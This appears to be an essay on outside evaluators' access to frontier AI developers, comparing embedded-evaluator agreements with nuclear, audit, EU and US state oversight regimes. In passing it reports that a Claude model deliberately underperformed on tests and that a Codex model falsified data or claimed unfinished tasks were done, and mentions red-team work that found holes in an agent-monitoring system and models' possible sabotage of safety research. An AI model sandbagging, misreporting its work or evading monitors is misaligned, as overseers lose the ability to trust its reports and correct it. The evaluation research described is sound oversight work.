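| Access | Like an employee's, with exclusions | Like an employee's in the plan, narrower so far | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Versions of the model from the run, transcripts, monitoring records | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests | Model internals |
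| Duration | Began October 2026 | Five-year investment plan | Four months | First of two planned assessments | Six weeks | Unclear |
| Payment | None, by METR's rules | Anthropic pays | Unclear | None, by METR's rules | None, but OpenAI covers computing | Unclear |
| Redactions | Anthropic has the last word, within set categories | Weaker publication rights than METR's | OpenAI can request them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI can request them, and results on internal-only models stay private | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
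| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to talk openly | Part of the plan | Approved staff, with limits on publication | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Right to state limits | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes, including refused requests | Unclear |

The biggest difference is in access to documents that nobody considered in advance. METR can see such a document at Anthropic unless it falls under an exclusion, whereas an assessor at OpenAI can see it only if it falls within the agreed scope or OpenAI grants a further request. An evaluator who depends on requests has to know what to ask for. In the earlier example of the ten test records, the overseer's first difficulty was finding out that ten existed.

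OpenAI's agreement with METR is more open than the others in one respect. The company plans to let METR set its own priorities within the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR could investigate any surprising result within that run, but not in other runs.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although in the long run it would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government. Neither arrangement exists yet. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, which isn't stated in the announcement, that would be $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's revenue. Losing Anthropic as a client would hurt Faculty, the much smaller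 Accenture business that leads the work, far more than it would hurt Accenture as a whole. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and alarming findings could hurt that work.

Goodfire's agreement looks more like consultancy than oversight. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the agreement to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. If that is right, Goodfire's owners gave up a large sum to stay separate, which is some evidence of their independence. But the possibility of a later sale would give them far more to lose than an evaluation fee.

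### Saying what could not be checked

OpenAI's terms from November 2025 show what evaluators have gained since. The contract excerpts it published required assessors to get written approval before publishing and to keep the agreement's terms confidential. If OpenAI had blocked a report, the assessor might not have been free to say so, in which case readers would not have known the report existed.

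Apollo Research now has what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce can disclose more about its access, and will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

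These rights make a refusal visible without forcing the company to disclose what it withheld. A developer can accept them fairly easily because it keeps its trade secret, though it can no longer present an incomplete examination as complete. Journalists and legislators can also ask about each refusal, which gives the company a small reason not to refuse.

METR used such a right in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential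 information that could help other developers move faster.

Because METR had the right to say all this, it opened its report with a summary of the redactions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know how much of the argument is missing, but they can't check the missing part. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A second group of experts might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

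The redactions are weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding bad news, because a company with a harmless explanation for its faster progress would also want to keep the details from competitors. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, so the right to explain the limits on a report doesn't guarantee that an evaluator can explain them fully.

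In an earlier case, the redacted material did make the company look worse. On 20 October METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report. The unredacted version contained past examples of worrying behaviour by models and showed how the company's monitoring had responded. 春夏冬 reports that after seeing these examples, METR thought two ways in which models might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items, which METR could not publish itself.

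Anthropic's power to redact may also be broader than the company described in October. It then described removing information only in categories defined in advance, though it decided what fell into them. METR writes that, for the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

A right to describe limits doesn't help an evaluator with evidence it doesn't know about. The FAA, for example, could not have complained that Boeing was withholding a simulator result that the FAA had never heard of. Transluce's agreement lets it examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. Apollo says some of the most serious risks arise in internal use, so the public may hear little about the models it has most reason to worry about. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of its foundation's board,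 will get the full findings.

### What OpenAI promised and what it granted

OpenAI's agreements quickly drew complaints that they fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

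The evaluators' own statements give these critics some support. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems.

Apollo's access to OpenAI's staff comes with two conditions. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

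The second condition is easier to defend, since it keeps gossip and misunderstandings out of a public report. The first is more worrying, because the people with the most important information may be the least willing to share it in front of their employer. An OpenAI employee with concerns is in a similar position to Boeing's delegated engineers, who had to report their conversations with the FAA to their own unit.

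OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for checking the company's main safety claims. A narrow assessment with the right records may indeed be more productive than giving six people unrestricted access to a large company.

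Security is also a serious concern. METR disclosed two incidents from earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but a developer has reason to be careful about letting such an organisation take confidential information off-site. METR also now works with two companies that compete directly with each other.

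These reasons justify screening staff, keeping the work on site and withholding technical secrets that have little to do with safety. They are a weaker explanation for why OpenAI must know which employee wants to talk. Anthropic has the same rivals and worries about leaks, yet it encourages its staff to speak to METR as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Its arrangement is too new to show whether this openness causes leaks, but Anthropic, a leading developer, thought the risk acceptable.

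Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and notes that the company invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the terms as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The terms probably do fulfil the accord, which requires much less. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether the company is working towards employee-like access or has quietly dropped it.

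Access aside, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo's team of six will have four months at OpenAI, or two person-years of work, to study all four of its questions.

In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that also call for time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is sensible when the finding is a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but when the finding is that OpenAI's safety tests are unreliable, it mainly protects the company from embarrassment.

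### The dismissed safety staff

By early October OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees accused of sharing information with METR. NPR reports that the employees later said they were worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Giving information to outsiders was part of his job, so it matters a great deal exactly what OpenAI had authorised. When the company announced its programme in November, Korbak called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back.

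Both accounts could be true, since the employees could have broken a confidentiality rule and still be right about the company's intentions. The dismissals alone do not show that OpenAI wanted to hide a safety problem, because most companies would dismiss staff who gave confidential material to outsiders without permission. Developers would also be less willing to let evaluators in if they thought employees could ignore the agreed limits.

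*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the dismissals expose the risks of letting AI companies oversee themselves. Karl Koch helps AI whistleblowers, which gives him a side in the dispute, but the point doesn't depend on who was right about these three people. An OpenAI employee deciding whether to tell an evaluator something has just seen colleagues lose their jobs after being accused of doing so. In the earlier model, that employee's *p* has gone up, and *V* is a salary and possibly a large holding of shares.

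A written rule would reduce this fear more than a general assurance would. It would list what staff can tell an evaluator without asking permission and protect anyone who stays within the list. Anthropic's instruction to its staff offers some of this protection, because an employee who talks openly to METR can point to it later.

### Do evaluators soften their findings to keep access?

Brundage and colleagues warned in January that evaluators might avoid findings that could lose them access. Evaluators have since published a good deal of criticism that the incentive to keep access should have discouraged.

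METR's October review is the strongest example. It appeared five days after Anthropic announced METR's new access, when METR had more to lose than ever. Anthropic had commissioned the review under older terms, which let the company block publication or delete any part. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. METR says Anthropic redacted nothing and that their exchanges before publication did not change METR's conclusions.

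METR has been critical of OpenAI as well. On 22 October it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. Less than a month later, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. A METR employee had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March and also found new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic later gave METR its widest access. In these cases at least, criticism didn't lead the companies to exclude METR.

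Apollo Research has also published unwelcome findings about both companies' models. It reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed in tests and showed strong signs of knowing that it was being tested. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data or pretended to have finished a task, but judged that the model probably could not cause catastrophic harm by scheming.

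This is good evidence against widespread suppression, but the reports criticise methods, monitoring or particular behaviours and then mostly accept the developer's overall conclusion that the danger is low. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, did the same in July when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks. It received the unredacted report, 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions, and agreed with the company's ratings. This pattern could arise because the developers are right and the reviewers are honest, or because cautious reviewers feel free to criticise the details but not to contradict the overall conclusion.

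METR's November assessment is a partial exception to the pattern, because the possible doubling of Anthropic's speed alarmed people outside the company and prompted calls for regulation. But the finding was not necessarily unwelcome to Anthropic. Evidence that a company's research is accelerating dangerously can embarrass it but also help it by convincing investors that it is ahead.

Outsiders can check more directly whether evaluators have softened their findings when the evaluators publish how they reached them. In March METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. In May METR (2026) published two versions of another review and explained the differences between them. The second version took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the underlying report. If every evaluator released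 its first draft with its final one, with the same redactions in both, readers could count how many of the changes favoured the developer.

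## Legal rights of access and what makes them work

An overseer with a legal right of access can write a harsh report without worrying about whether the firm will let it back in. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work inside every operating nuclear power plant in the United States because federal rules require the owners to admit them. METR, by contrast, works in Anthropic's offices at Anthropic's invitation.

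Some rights of access have nevertheless given their holders almost nothing for years. Whether one works depends on five things:

1. who may invoke it;
2. what it covers, since a right to read documents doesn't let anyone test a product;
3. how fast the firm must comply;
4. what refusal costs;
5. whether the holder has the skill to use what it gets.

The cost of refusal depends on more than the size of the penalty. Let *A* be what it would cost the firm to give access, *F* the penalty for refusing, and *q* the chance that the firm will have to pay it. On money alone, the firm gives access only when

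*q* × *F* > *A*.

A large penalty for refusing access can deter a firm less than a smaller one that it thinks it is more likely to pay. Suppose access would cost the firm 30. If the firm sees a 2% chance of paying a penalty of 1,000, refusing has an expected cost of 20, so it refuses. If it sees a 50% chance of paying a penalty of 100, refusing has an expected cost of 50, so it complies.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

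The American rule on nuclear inspections, 10 CFR 50.70, is unusually thorough. According to the text on FindLaw, a plant's owner must open its records, premises and activities to the NRC and give inspectors a rent-free office on the site where nobody can watch or overhear them. Once inspectors have shown identification and followed the security and radiation rules, they get the same immediate access as regular employees. At a power reactor, staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

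As early as 1979, an inspector questioned whether the entry procedures at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin satisfied the rule, according to correspondence published by the NRC.

Refusing access would be expensive for a plant's owner, because the NRC can order the plant to shut down. When the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed for two years, its owner, FirstEnergy, spent $348 million on replacement electricity, or nearly half a million dollars a day. The right of access is therefore strong in who holds it, what it covers, how fast it works and what refusal costs, but the inspectors at Davis-Besse lacked the knowledge to use it.

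#### The hole in the reactor lid

In March 2002 FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes, and the acid had eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held the water in, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

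The corrosion had gone on for at least four years while resident inspectors were at the plant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) lists the signs that the inspectors knew about. Unexplained leakage from the cooling system had risen from 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8. After FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, leakage was still at least two and a half times its old level, though well under the legal limit of one gallon a minute. Air coolers that had seldom needed cleaning needed it 28 times in under three years. Acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected particles of rust.

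A FirstEnergy official said that during a shutdown in 2000 he showed one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember the photographs, but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant. He assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting. FirstEnergy wrongly recorded that it had done so. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had misled the NRC.

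FirstEnergy's false records only partly explain the failure, because the inspectors had seen enough to be suspicious. They didn't know that acid and rust could mean a corroding lid, so they didn't pass on what they had seen to specialists who might have known. A regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 shutdown had not heard of the NRC's own bulletins on acid corrosion. The post of senior engineer for the plant was vacant for much of the period. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the company less. An NRC task force added that neither the agency nor the industry had properly studied experience at other plants.

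The NRC also hesitated when it did suspect a problem. In August 2001 it asked the owners of vulnerable reactors to inspect the tubes by the end of the year, which required a shutdown. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refuelling in spring. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of waiting, and that even that low estimate exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepted.

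The NRC's inspector general said staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about the cost to FirstEnergy. The agency's chairman sharply criticised the inspector general's report, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. If the inspector general was right, a regulator with secure access and no income at stake still gave weight to the firm's finances.

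#### Fewer inspection hours

In March 2026 the NRC cut its routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%. Each plant keeps at least two resident inspectors (NRC, 2026). The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cut by citing 25 years of improving performance and inspections that took many hours but found little. Inspectors will do some of the work remotely when documents and interviews are enough.

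Cutting unproductive inspections is sensible, and two people can't follow up everything in a power plant. But the NRC also expects to document fewer findings of very low safety significance. At Davis-Besse, each leak looked insignificant on its own, and the leaks disappeared from inspection reports after the agency restricted the reports in 2000 to issues of more than minor significance.

### American inspections of Chinese audit firms

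The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets the PCAOB, the American audit overseer, inspect any firm that audits a company listed in the United States, wherever the firm is based. It does so in more than 50 jurisdictions, but the authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong obstructed its inspections until 2022.

The PCAOB had a clear right of access and experienced inspectors, but the penalties for refusing were small. In 2015 the Chinese affiliates of the four biggest accounting networks each paid $500,000 to settle a case over documents they had refused to give the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB. The PCAOB's inspectors waited another seven years for access. Larger fines might not have helped, because Chinese law restricted what the audit firms could hand over, and American fines on those firms put little pressure on the Chinese government, which made the decision.

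In the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, Congress shifted the threat from audit firms to the companies they audited. The Chinese government could ignore pressure on a few auditors more easily than the loss of the New York market. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that the authorities in China had obstructed its inspections, the SEC would ban trading in the companies that the uninspected firms audited. This threatened about 200 companies based in China, according to Rappler (2023).

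The PCAOB formally found obstruction in 2021. On 26 August 2022 it signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry.

#### How the PCAOB tested its access

According to PCAOB (2022), complete access meant that its staff could:

- choose the firms, audits and possible violations to examine without consulting the Chinese authorities;
- see the complete audit papers and keep what they needed;
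- interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

More than 30 staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing whether the agreement worked. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and eight audits. They deliberately included the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. One of the firms disclosed new information on the first day, so the inspectors added another audit. To test whether the authorities would meet deadlines, the inspectors also asked for documents in two batches, one due halfway through and the other at the end, and received both on time.

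This is a good way to test a right of access, because an overseer that asks only for easy files learns little about whether it can get the hard ones. The free choice of audits also kept the firms from hand-picking the evidence, as in the earlier example of the ten test records.

In December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction, and in May 2023 it published the inspection reports. The inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four audits at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their work. The PCAOB called these rates unacceptable but said they were in line with first inspections elsewhere. The inspectors found problems that would otherwise have gone unchecked, though eight audits, chosen partly because they looked risky, can't show how good Chinese auditing was in general.

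#### Did the threat produce the access?

For a policy case, this is close to a controlled test. The PCAOB had the same right under the same law for almost twenty years, and more than a decade of negotiation failed to get China to honour it. China agreed to do so within two years of Congress adding a serious penalty. Beijing also had other reasons to compromise in 2022. Chinese companies' shares had fallen sharply and officials wanted to calm investors, although fear of delisting had helped cause the fall.

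The threat had a downside. Two weeks before the agreement, five big state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The threat of losing a market can't compel a company that is prepared to give it up.

Congress strengthened the threat in December 2022 by shortening the period of obstruction from three years to two. The PCAOB has also punished violations since it gained access, fining three firms and four people a total of $7.9 million in November 2023, according to its *All International Updates*.

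George Botic, a PCAOB board member, said in the PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors* that by September 2025 it was in its fourth year of inspecting audit firms in China and Hong Kong and had reported critical findings at every firm it had inspected there. About 70 companies from mainland China had listed in the United States that year, and most used auditors based outside China. A company may pick a distant auditor because it will check less, though foreign auditors may also be competent, and the PCAOB can inspect them more easily. Botic promised close scrutiny.

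The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has doubts about China's compliance, and told senators in February that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the visit as part of an effort to sustain the agreement. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side insisted it would not lower its standards in China. The access has lasted four years, but China could still withdraw it, and the ban on trading would follow.

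Inspections seem to improve audits as well as expose bad ones. Botic cited a 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux, which found that foreign companies listed in the United States had better audits where the PCAOB could inspect the auditor, even in countries with a good regulator of their own. The countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, so the association doesn't prove that inspections made the audits better.

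### Researchers' right to platform data in the European Union

The Digital Services Act, the law under which the European Commission supervises large online platforms, gives outside researchers some rights of access. Under one part of Article 40, platforms must let qualifying researchers use data that is already public, such as posts and the number of people who viewed them. Under another part, a researcher can apply to a national regulator for data that only the platform holds. The regulator checks the researcher's independence, security and purpose, then sends the platform a formal request.

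The research must concern risks to society in the EU. As Kalkar and colleagues note, the researcher must also show that the data and the time requested are necessary and proportionate. The platform has 15 days to object and propose other data or another way to provide it, and the regulator has another 15 to decide.

An objection should therefore delay access by about a month. But researchers waited much longer, because the right to non-public data couldn't work until the Commission's detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, more than 20 months after the Act began to apply in full in February 2024.

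The right to public data took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023. That December, the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, partly over obstacles to researchers, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for those obstacles and two other breaches. In October 2025, it also took the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok put researchers through burdensome procedures that could leave them with partial or unreliable data.

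Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, so *F* is large, but researchers cannot impose them. If a platform turns away a political scientist before an election, she has to hope that the Commission takes up the issue, and a fine two years later won't bring back the chance to study the campaign. For a single refused researcher, *q* must be very small. The value of the right depends heavily on whether the Commission treats refusals as a priority. The case against X suggests that it does, but that it acts slowly.

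### The EU's powers over AI developers

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. No government had these powers when Britain's institute began testing models with developers' permission.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has obeyed the law, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can require access through an interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and it sets the deadline. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses access or supplies incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

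The duties on developers began in August 2025, but these enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but it did not propose changing the start date for these powers.

Four months is too short to judge them. The case against X took almost two years from opening to fine. At that pace, a developer that refused access in August 2026 would be fined in the summer of 2028, several generations of models later. The threat alone may work sooner, as the American one did in China, where the government gave in before the SEC had imposed any bans.

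The Commission's powers under Articles 91 and 92 have two weaknesses. They don't make a developer wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so the Commission has no guaranteed period for testing. The Commission may also have to rely on outside experts. Those best able to evaluate an advanced model include private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on the same developers for other access and may worry about losing it. The Commission could reduce this problem by employing enough of its own testers or by promising outside experts several years of work.

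### American laws on reports and audits

American states have moved faster than Congress, but most of their laws require developers to report information to the state and don't let anyone examine a model. The table, which draws partly on the survey by Kalkar and colleagues, includes two measures that are still proposals.

| Measure | Status | What developers must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
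| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | State agencies, from what developers report |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nothing | Verification bodies that the state approves, if a company invites them |
| New York RAISE Act | Due to take effect January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | A new state office |
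| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nothing | Up to five approved bodies, in a pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Undergo a yearly audit from 2028 | Independent auditors |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Undergo an assessment every six months | Bodies licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Senate bill on pre-release access | Blocked 29 September 2026 | Give access to a model 45 days before release | None, because the bill failed |

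California's SB 53 follows an approach its supporters call "trust but verify", which Ziosi (2026) describes in *Trust but Verify*. Developers know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their safety practices. It also makes them disclose the evidence and lets government bodies check their claims. The information should help legislators write better laws later. Ziosi also says that California will have to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

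SB 53 does not give the state a right to run its own tests on a model before release. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, a developer usually has 15 days to report a serious incident, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A hypothetical new model that earned $10 million a day would bring in that amount in less than two and a half hours. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but developers probably fear publicity more than fines of either size.

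Connecticut offers a reward instead of a penalty. A company that passes an approved check can use the result as supporting evidence if it is sued. This may attract cautious companies, but a developer that expects to fail won't take part. Its absence won't prove anything, because the scheme is voluntary.

#### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first of these states to require outside audits of large frontier developers, which cover how the developers assess catastrophic risks. The law sets the timetable, so no official has to order an audit, and a developer can't avoid one by distancing itself from an auditor.

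The law requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of the developers, but it doesn't name a body to decide who qualifies. If "financially independent" only rules out auditors who own shares in the developer, an auditor could earn most of its income from one client and still qualify. If it rules out any auditor that needs the client's fees, few may be left. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of skilled evaluators is already small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. A companion law to California's SB 813 creates a register of AI auditors that might help Illinois find candidates, but auditors don't have to register until 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin.

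If audits are yearly, a developer could release a powerful model the day after one ends, and almost a year could pass before an auditor had to look at it. The FRONTIER AI Act would halve the maximum delay.

#### What Congress has declined to do

The Senate bill would have addressed this timing problem by requiring access 45 days before release. That would have left time for a three-week American review and another three weeks of testing by somebody else, more than the British institute could count on in autumn 2026. Opponents blocked the bill on 29 September 2026, the same day leading developers signed the voluntary White House accord.

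The FRONTIER AI Act has supporters in both parties, but Congress has not passed it. A rival discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also proposes audits every six months. It would license auditors through the federal AI testing centre, protect them from most lawsuits, and override some state laws. If Congress overrode the Illinois audits and the federal replacement then stalled or lost its funding, the United States would have less compulsory checking than existing laws provide for.

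Most of these measures also cover only the developer. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an organisation using someone else's AI often can't get the information needed to judge it, and so can't give that information to an evaluator. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. When the state auditor asked for data, the agency failed to supply it in a complete, credible and timely form, so the right to examine the agency was of limited use.

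### Britain's skilled tester without a legal right

Britain has the reverse of the Illinois problem. Its AI Security Institute has spent years learning to test advanced models, but no British law requires developers to provide them. Labour promised binding rules in 2024 but has not passed such a law.

Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, as the United States made inspection a condition of listing in New York. The threat of exclusion would be weaker, because Britain is a much smaller market and a developer could launch there later. But a law might have helped in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the institute. A company with a legal duty to Britain would have had a reason to refuse that informal request. It might also have been caught between two governments, as the Chinese audit firms were before 2022, and only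 an agreement between the governments resolved that conflict.

### Objections to compulsory access

#### Leaks

Each additional person with access to a model gives spies and thieves another way to reach it. METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that evaluators are targets.

RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* proposes standard levels of access, from sending a model questions to examining its inner workings. Each evaluator would get only the access and data its task needs, for a limited time. RUSI also recommends that developers not let security concerns hinder safety-critical evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that licenses evaluators, or a contractor it trusts, check the evaluators' security, so that a developer couldn't use the check to exclude a critic. An evaluator that mishandled secrets could lose its licence.

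Giving overseers only the access they need makes it harder for them to discover what they didn't know to ask for. This is less of a problem if they can read widely without copying much. The PCAOB's inspectors read thousands of pages on site in Hong Kong and took away what they needed to support their findings. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, using controlled environments that restrict copying.

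#### Trade secrets

A developer may fear that its methods will reach a rival through an evaluator who works for both. Much of the dispute over confidentiality is about who decides. Anthropic makes the final decision on redactions to METR's reports. Under the EU's platform rules, a company that objects to an access request must offer an alternative, and a regulator decides. Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitration body with the same power over AI developers.

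Even with a good arbitrator, an evaluator may not get the information it needs, because the arbitrator rules for the company or the information doesn't exist. Kalkar and colleagues would then let the evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a finding. The developer would gain nothing by hiding information, provided that customers and regulators treat this result as less than a pass. The full report would go only to the developer and the licensing body, while the public would be told the result, what the evaluation covered and its limits. This protects secrets, but the public would have to trust the licensing body to act on the parts they can't see.

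#### Delay

Compulsory testing before release costs a developer sales and may help a competitor in a country that doesn't require it. It can also delay a safer model. An audit on a fixed timetable, as in Illinois, avoids these problems because the developer doesn't have to wait for it before releasing a model. A law that does make developers wait can also set a deadline for the overseer, after which the release goes ahead unless a regulator has found a reason to stop it.

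The harder problem is deciding how often a new testing period should begin. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version tested, and that a new version needs a fresh review. If a developer updates a model every month and each update needs 45 days of testing, at least one version will always be waiting for its review to finish. A workable law would have to reserve the full period for large changes and accept a quick check for small ones. It would also need someone other than the developer to classify each change, because developers can have a strong incentive to present a large change as a small one, as Boeing had with its new flight-control software.

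#### Political misuse

Developers also have reason to fear the government. Officials who can demand a model may use that power against a company they dislike or to favour its competitor. They might also want to use the model's hacking abilities themselves. The White House has already shown with an informal request that it can decide who sees a model.

One answer is to separate the power to examine a model from the power to stop it. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would allow government action only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. This limit would make political interference harder. Kalkar and colleagues object to building oversight around such extreme cases, because most harm from AI falls far below the threshold. Under the draft, evaluators could document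 that harm in detail, but the government could not act on it.

Lawmakers can also limit officials' choice of target. If the law requires inspections of every developer above a certain size on fixed dates, officials can't single out one company. But fixed dates give a company time to tidy up, which is why nuclear plants may not announce an inspector's arrival. Audit firms know that the PCAOB will inspect them, but it avoids this problem by choosing which audits to examine.
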